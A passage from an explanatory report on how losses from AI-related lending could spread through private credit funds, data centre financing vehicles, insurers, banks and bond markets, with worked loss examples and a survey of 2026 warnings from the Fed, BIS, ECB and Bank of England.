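Private lenders as a group could bear a loss of about $30 billion, which is 1.2% of the $2.5 trillion that borrowers owe them. The average fund would lose 0.75% of its loans. The AI loans pay 6.2 percentage points over the benchmark, or about $12 billion a year, so the loss would equal roughly two and a half years of that extra interest. Even if half the AI loans defaulted and lenders recovered only 30% of the money, they would lose $70 billion, less than 3% of the market.

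But the calculation leaves out bonds and shares, which are much larger. In its November report, the Federal Reserve estimates that publicly traded debt for advanced computing exceeds $1.1 trillion, according to a Chinese summary, *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026).

| Holding | Amount | Assumed shock | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private loans to AI companies | $200 billion | 30% default, half recovered | $30 billion |
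| Publicly traded debt for advanced computing | $1.1 trillion | Yields rise by 1 point | About $77 billion |
| Meta's shares | $1.6 trillion | Price falls by 20% | $320 billion |

The bond figure assumes that prices fall by 7% for each percentage point rise in yield, which is typical of bonds whose payments are on average about seven years away. It also assumes no defaults, so investors who keep their bonds until they mature would still get all their money back. Debt owed by data centre vehicles could be missing from both of the first two rows. For example, Hyperion's $26 billion, equal to about an eighth of the Bulletin's total, could be missing because investors bought those bonds privately and PitchBook may not class the vehicle as an AI company.

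Adding the rows together would be a poor way to measure the danger, because an investor who bought shares with borrowed money still has to repay the loan if the shares fall, while a saver who used their own money is poorer but owes nothing.

### Shareholders and bondholders

Shareholders take the first loss and bear most of it. Some of it reaches the wider economy because people who feel poorer spend less. The BIS annual report says that the value of shares relative to income has more than doubled since 2010, so a fall in share prices would now affect spending more than before. It would also affect other countries, since American companies make up about 64% of a widely used index of global shares. In the euro area, American technology and AI companies account for 16–26% of the shares that investors other than banks hold, according to Realtid.

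Borrowing makes a fall in share prices worse because it can force investors to sell. Suppose a hedge fund has $100 million of its own, borrows $300 million and buys $400 million of shares. A 10% fall costs it $40 million, leaving $360 million of shares and $60 million of its own money. If its lenders limit its holdings to four times its own money, it has to sell a third of its remaining shares to get down to $240 million, which pushes prices down for everyone else. Fed Governor Michael Barr warned of this kind of forced selling in November, Mint reports. Hedge fund leverage was then at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, although a small number of funds accounted for most of it.

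Bondholders are safer, at least if they lent to Alphabet, Amazon, Meta or Microsoft. These companies could repay their debts from their other businesses, and they can also stop ordering new data centres.

If hyperscalers cut orders in a bust, they could keep paying their own creditors while their suppliers default, leaving the losses with the suppliers' creditors. The engineering and construction firms that build data centres have comparatively weak balance sheets and have borrowed heavily, according to the BIS annual report. Chipmakers would lose orders too. In Korea, five firms earned 43% of the country's export revenue in the first quarter of 2026, up from 27% two years earlier, according to Aldasoro and colleagues in their July Bulletin.

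### Vehicles that need a new loan

A data centre vehicle can fail even if its tenant pays the rent every month. In the earlier example, Harbour's vehicle borrowed $8 billion against a centre worth $10 billion. Suppose the loan falls due after five years, the vehicle has repaid none of it, and data centre prices have dropped by 20%, leaving the centre worth $8 billion. If new lenders will lend only 70% of that value, the vehicle can borrow $5.6 billion and its owners have to find the other $2.4 billion, which is more than the $2 billion they put in at the start.

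The owners might give up the building, but the lenders would then have a building with a paying tenant and a long lease, so extending the loan could suit both sides. Private credit funds can agree to an extension more easily than bondholders can. If the tenant has guaranteed the building's value, as Meta did, the tenant covers much of the loss.

Refinancing becomes dangerous when many vehicles need it at once. Moody's has warned that weaker borrowers may struggle to refinance loans due in 2027–29, according to iAfrica's *US Federal Reserve Names AI as Top Financial-Stability Risk*. The BIS box on shadow borrowing lists refinancing pressure among the ways a shock could spread from a vehicle to its backers, because banks also provide funding lines to the vehicles.

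### Why most private credit funds can't have a run

Private credit funds own loans that are hard to sell quickly and whose value the managers estimate themselves. If investors could withdraw whenever they liked, they would have good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble.

Suppose a fund has 100 shares, each owned by a different investor, and holds loans that its manager values at $10,000. An investor who leaves receives $100. If the loans are worth only $9,000, each share should be worth $90. But if 50 investors leave with $100 each, the other 50 are left with $4,000, or $80 each. The remaining investors bear the losses of those who left, so each investor has a reason to leave before the others.

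A closed-end fund doesn't let investors withdraw until its loans have run their course. Investors can still lose money, but they can't force the manager to sell loans at a bad price. This strongly supports the Bulletin's mild judgement and applies to most private credit.

Many newer funds, often sold to individual savers, are only partly closed. They let investors withdraw every quarter, typically up to 5% of the fund. In the example, five investors could withdraw $100 each, leaving the other 95 with $8,500, or $89.47 each. The cap prevents nearly all of the harm to those who stay, as long as the manager enforces it.

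Withdrawals of 5% a quarter add up to almost a fifth of the fund in a year. If loans last 4.8 years and fall due evenly, repayments bring in about 5.2% of the portfolio each quarter. That would just cover the withdrawals, unless borrowers in difficulty ask for more time or the fund has to repay debts of its own. *AI disruption in private credit* cites research that found cash and loan repayments usually fall short when investors withdraw the full 5% every quarter.

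### What the 2026 withdrawals showed

In early 2026, a large business development company (BDC) that doesn't trade on an exchange went over its withdrawal cap for the first time. Managers can be tempted to pay out more than they have to, perhaps because refusing would scare off future investors. By June, according to the BIS annual report, some funds had sold assets and returned money to investors although no contract required it.

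According to 樊's summary of the Fed report, BDCs were still limiting withdrawals in November, and more money was leaving them than coming in. The Fed nevertheless rated funding risks across the financial system as moderate.

The withdrawals showed that capping withdrawals protects a fund less than barring them, because a manager can waive a cap. They also showed that funds with caps can lose money to withdrawals for most of a year without setting off a wider crisis. The sums at risk are fairly small. Unlisted BDCs hold roughly $29 billion, about a quarter of what BDCs have lent to software firms ($115 billion). Listed BDCs hold most of the rest, and their investors leave by selling their shares to someone else, which takes no cash out of the fund.

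### Insurers and banks

A fund's investors take its losses before its bank does. Suppose a fund holds $100 million of loans, investors and a bank each provided half the money, and a quarter of the loans are to AI companies. With the same default and recovery rates as before, the fund loses $3.75 million. That is 7.5% of the investors' money, and the bank loses nothing. The bank would lose money only if the fund's loans lost more than half their value. Long before then, it might reduce its lending to the fund, which would have to sell loans or stop making new ones.

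Insurance companies invest in private credit and in the debt of data centre vehicles, and some now also insure banks against losses on AI loans, so they could bear losses in both roles. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *AI bubble fears push lenders that bankrolled boom to pull back*, a bank typically passes on 20–50% of a loan's risk and pays a premium of 50–70% of what it expects to earn on the insured part. Such a high premium suggests that the banks badly want to reduce their exposure.

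If a bank insures 40% of a $500 million loan and half the loan is lost, the insurer pays $100 million and the bank loses $150 million. The total loss is still $250 million, but spreading it helps if the insurers are financially strong and hold little other AI debt. More than 70 insurers now offer credit insurance for project finance, compared with a handful ten years ago, so the risk is at least widely spread. Life insurers can usually wait out a fall in bond prices because they owe most of their money far in the future, but the Fed found that their leverage was high by historical standards.

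The largest American banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to AI finance. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) reports that the Fed counted exposure to large technology firms, data centre developers, special-purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities. The total is a poor guide to likely losses because a loan to Microsoft or a power company is much safer than one to a neocloud. A 1% loss on the total would be about $10 billion, and a 5% loss about $50 billion.

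Banks seem able to absorb losses on that scale. According to the Fed, their capital (the money that absorbs losses before depositors do) is near a historical high, but they have large unrealised losses on fixed-rate assets, which would grow if long-term interest rates rose. Bad loans in the euro area were at a record low of 2.2% in September. The European Central Bank (ECB) simulated a "severe shock" to private credit worldwide and found that direct losses to euro area financial institutions would be "limited", according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

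Losses could also spread indirectly, because banks and funds that have lost money often become more cautious with all their borrowers, including those with no connection to AI. A dental chain, for example, could lose its loan because its lender lost money on a data centre. In its annual report, the BIS is most concerned about smaller companies, which rely on private credit more than they used to and provide a large share of new jobs.

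### Loans that could fail if AI succeeds

Private credit funds have lent far more to software companies than to the Bulletin's AI firms. Loans to companies that sell software by subscription grew from almost $8 billion in 2015 to over $500 billion at the end of 2025, according to *Private credit's software lending meets AI disruption*. AI could take customers from these companies, or help new competitors force them to cut prices.

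Lenders to both data centres and software companies could lose money whether AI does well or badly. Software companies may lose customers if it does well, and data centres may fail to repay their loans if it does badly. The two sets of loans don't hedge each other, because the most a lender can gain on either is repayment with interest, which doesn't offset the losses on the other. The table assumes that if either group gets into trouble, 30% of its loans default and lenders recover half.

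| What happens to AI | Loss on AI loans | Loss on software loans | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| It earns well and software companies adapt | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| It earns too little to pay for the data centres | $30 billion | $0 | $30 billion |
| It earns well and displaces software | $0 | $75 billion | $75 billion |
| It displaces software but is too cheap to pay for the data centres | $30 billion | $75 billion | $105 billion |

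Lenders could therefore lose on either kind of loan. Holding both still spreads the risk, because only one kind goes bad in the second and third rows. The fourth row is the worst for lenders, and it is plausible. The ECB has named cheaper AI models as something that could disappoint investors in today's leading companies, and software firms would find cheap AI just as hard to compete with. The total might be a little lower than $105 billion, because the two groups of borrowers may overlap.

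So far the software loans are performing well. BDCs, which have to publish their holdings, reported that borrowers were behind on less than 1% of software loans at the end of 2025, a smaller share than for their other loans. Most of the loans have collateral and rank ahead of a borrower's other debts, and the BDCs themselves have little debt. *AI disruption in private credit* concludes that current indicators "do not point to stress", but warns that they react slowly. Some borrowers can add interest to their debt instead of paying it in cash, which delays the first missed payment.

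About 60% of BDCs' software lending goes to companies that borrow from at least seven BDCs, up from under 10% in 2015. Each fund therefore has less at risk with any one borrower, but more funds lose money when a borrower fails. The five largest BDCs hold about 37% of the software loans.

### Whether falling shares disturbed credit

A recent fall in software companies' share prices gives a partial test of how losses spread. Between October 2025 and February 2026, these shares fell by almost 30%. Shares in business development companies (BDCs), which lend to software companies, fell by about 10% on average, and the BDCs with the most software loans did about 5 percentage points worse than those with the fewest. The fall hurt the lenders' shareholders within months but had little visible effect on the loans themselves.

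This partly conflicts with the July finding that shareholders valued BDCs much the same whatever their software exposure. The July comparison mostly uses data up to the end of 2025, and it looks at share prices relative to dividends, not how far prices fell. Shareholders may have started to distinguish between the funds in early 2026.

The second test came in the autumn, when major share indices fell about 4–6% over three months and weaker AI borrowers had to pay much more to borrow. Lenders also became less willing to finance data centres. Some of this financing comes from asset-backed securities, which are bonds meant to be repaid from the income of particular assets. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that the five-year spread on single-A securities backed by data centres averaged 2.57 percentage points over the latest three months, up from 1.95 in the first quarter. Sales of these securities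 and of similar mortgage bonds fell by about 20% from a year earlier. The Dutch bank ING put around $500 million of data centre loans up for sale, and some companies shelved planned bond offerings.

The biggest companies kept borrowing. Goldman Sachs counted $296 billion of hyperscaler bonds by November, more than the $250 billion it had forecast for the whole year, and raised its 2027 forecast to $440 billion. Investors demanded a higher premium to lend to them. Spreads on their ten-year bonds had widened by about 0.5 percentage points during the year, compared with 0.2 for strong industrial companies. Across all industries, the Fed found that spreads had hardly changed on investment-grade bonds and had risen slightly on riskier ones.

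Lenders seem to have been choosing between borrowers rather than refusing everyone, as they should in a healthy credit market after bad news. But a 4–6% fall in shares is a mild test. The BIS annual report shows that shares and corporate bonds rarely fall sharply together, and the two main exceptions, in October 2008 and March 2020, both came during crises. Credit could behave very differently if AI shares lost a third of their value.

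### Pressure on government bonds

AI borrowing could raise costs for other borrowers even if every company repays. Governments and hyperscalers sell long-term bonds to many of the same investors, so heavy corporate borrowing may force governments to offer higher yields. In September, according to The Standard, the BIS suggested that AI debt might be contributing to the rise in government yields, along with older worries about public debt. Realtid's *ECB varnar* reports that ECB Vice-President Boris Vujčić warned in November that competition for investors' money could raise financing costs or crowd out other investment.

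Neither has published an estimate of the size of the effect. AI borrowing is big enough to matter in at least one part of the market, as hyperscalers now account for nearly 8% of investment-grade euro bonds with more than ten years left to run.

This upward pressure on yields comes during the boom. If AI investment collapsed, the companies would sell fewer bonds and nervous investors would probably buy government debt, so yields might well fall. It is more worrying if yields rise first. Higher yields make data centres more expensive to finance, reduce what investors will pay for shares and add to banks' losses on older bonds, and all of this could happen before AI revenue disappoints.

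### How official judgement moved

The BIS's tone had already changed by June. Its annual report warned that a reversal of AI optimism could have "major financial consequences". *How AI boom exposes investors to risk* (Wu, 2026) highlighted the BIS's concern about money reaching AI through loosely regulated private credit.

In September Frank Smets qualified his remark that there were "no signs of stress". He called investors' appetite for risk "remarkably resilient" but was unsure it could last if yields kept rising. The two views are compatible because stress is observable now, while a vulnerability is a weakness that would make a future shock worse. Most official warnings in 2026 were about vulnerabilities.

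Concern about AI rose most visibly at the Fed. *AI rockets to top of worries about financial system* (Schroeder, 2026) reports that 87% of the people the Fed surveyed in the autumn named AI as a risk, up from 50% in the May *Financial Stability Report* (Federal Reserve, 2026). The autumn survey had only 23 respondents, so 87% is 20 people. Their answers also covered cyberattacks and high share prices, so the rise doesn't measure worry about debt alone. In *Some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence*, Barr (2026) said this was his fourth speech in a year devoted entirely to AI.

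Barr worried most about how hard the debt is to trace. The riskier parts of developers' lease-backed debt may end up with high-yield bond funds, insurers, business development companies and other private lenders, according to UA.News' *US Federal Reserve finds over $3 trillion in off-balance-sheet AI obligations*. If investors can't tell who holds the bad loans, they may sell everything that looks similar.

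The Bank of England also described AI finance as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". The ECB compared the rapid move to debt with both the dot-com bubble and the American mortgage bubble of the 2000s, but did not call AI a bubble.

AI debt resembles the mortgage debt of 2008 more in its opacity than in the strength of its borrowers. In 2008 many borrowers were households with few savings, whereas the biggest AI borrowers are among the most profitable companies in the world. The French economist Julien Pillot argues in Atlantico's *Le rapport de la BCE sur l’impact de l’IA* (2026) that banks are now solid, cash is plentiful and the technology giants can absorb losses. The Fed also found that household debt was below its historical median relative to GDP.

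### What supervisors have done

Supervisors have so far mostly monitored the risks and made proposals. In its November report, the Fed calls for "close monitoring" of the links between technology companies, bond markets, private lenders and financing vehicles. The BIS wants governments to strengthen financial stability outside the banking sector, where most of the new risk has built up.

The ECB has the most specific ideas. Vujčić wants funds' withdrawal terms to match how quickly the funds can sell their assets, which would directly address the problem that the 2026 withdrawals exposed. The ECB also favours larger cash buffers at money market funds and is considering limits on hedge fund leverage. Vujčić admitted that authorities still have few tools for dealing with risks outside the banks.

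On the day the Bank of England warned about AI, it also set out measures that would lower British banks' capital requirements by another 0.3 percentage points and free up around £100 billion for lending, Bloomberg reports. The warning and the lower requirements are consistent if British banks already have more capital than they need. But the measures would still reduce the capital banks must hold to absorb losses, and Bloomberg mentions nothing that would prevent the extra lending from going to data centres.
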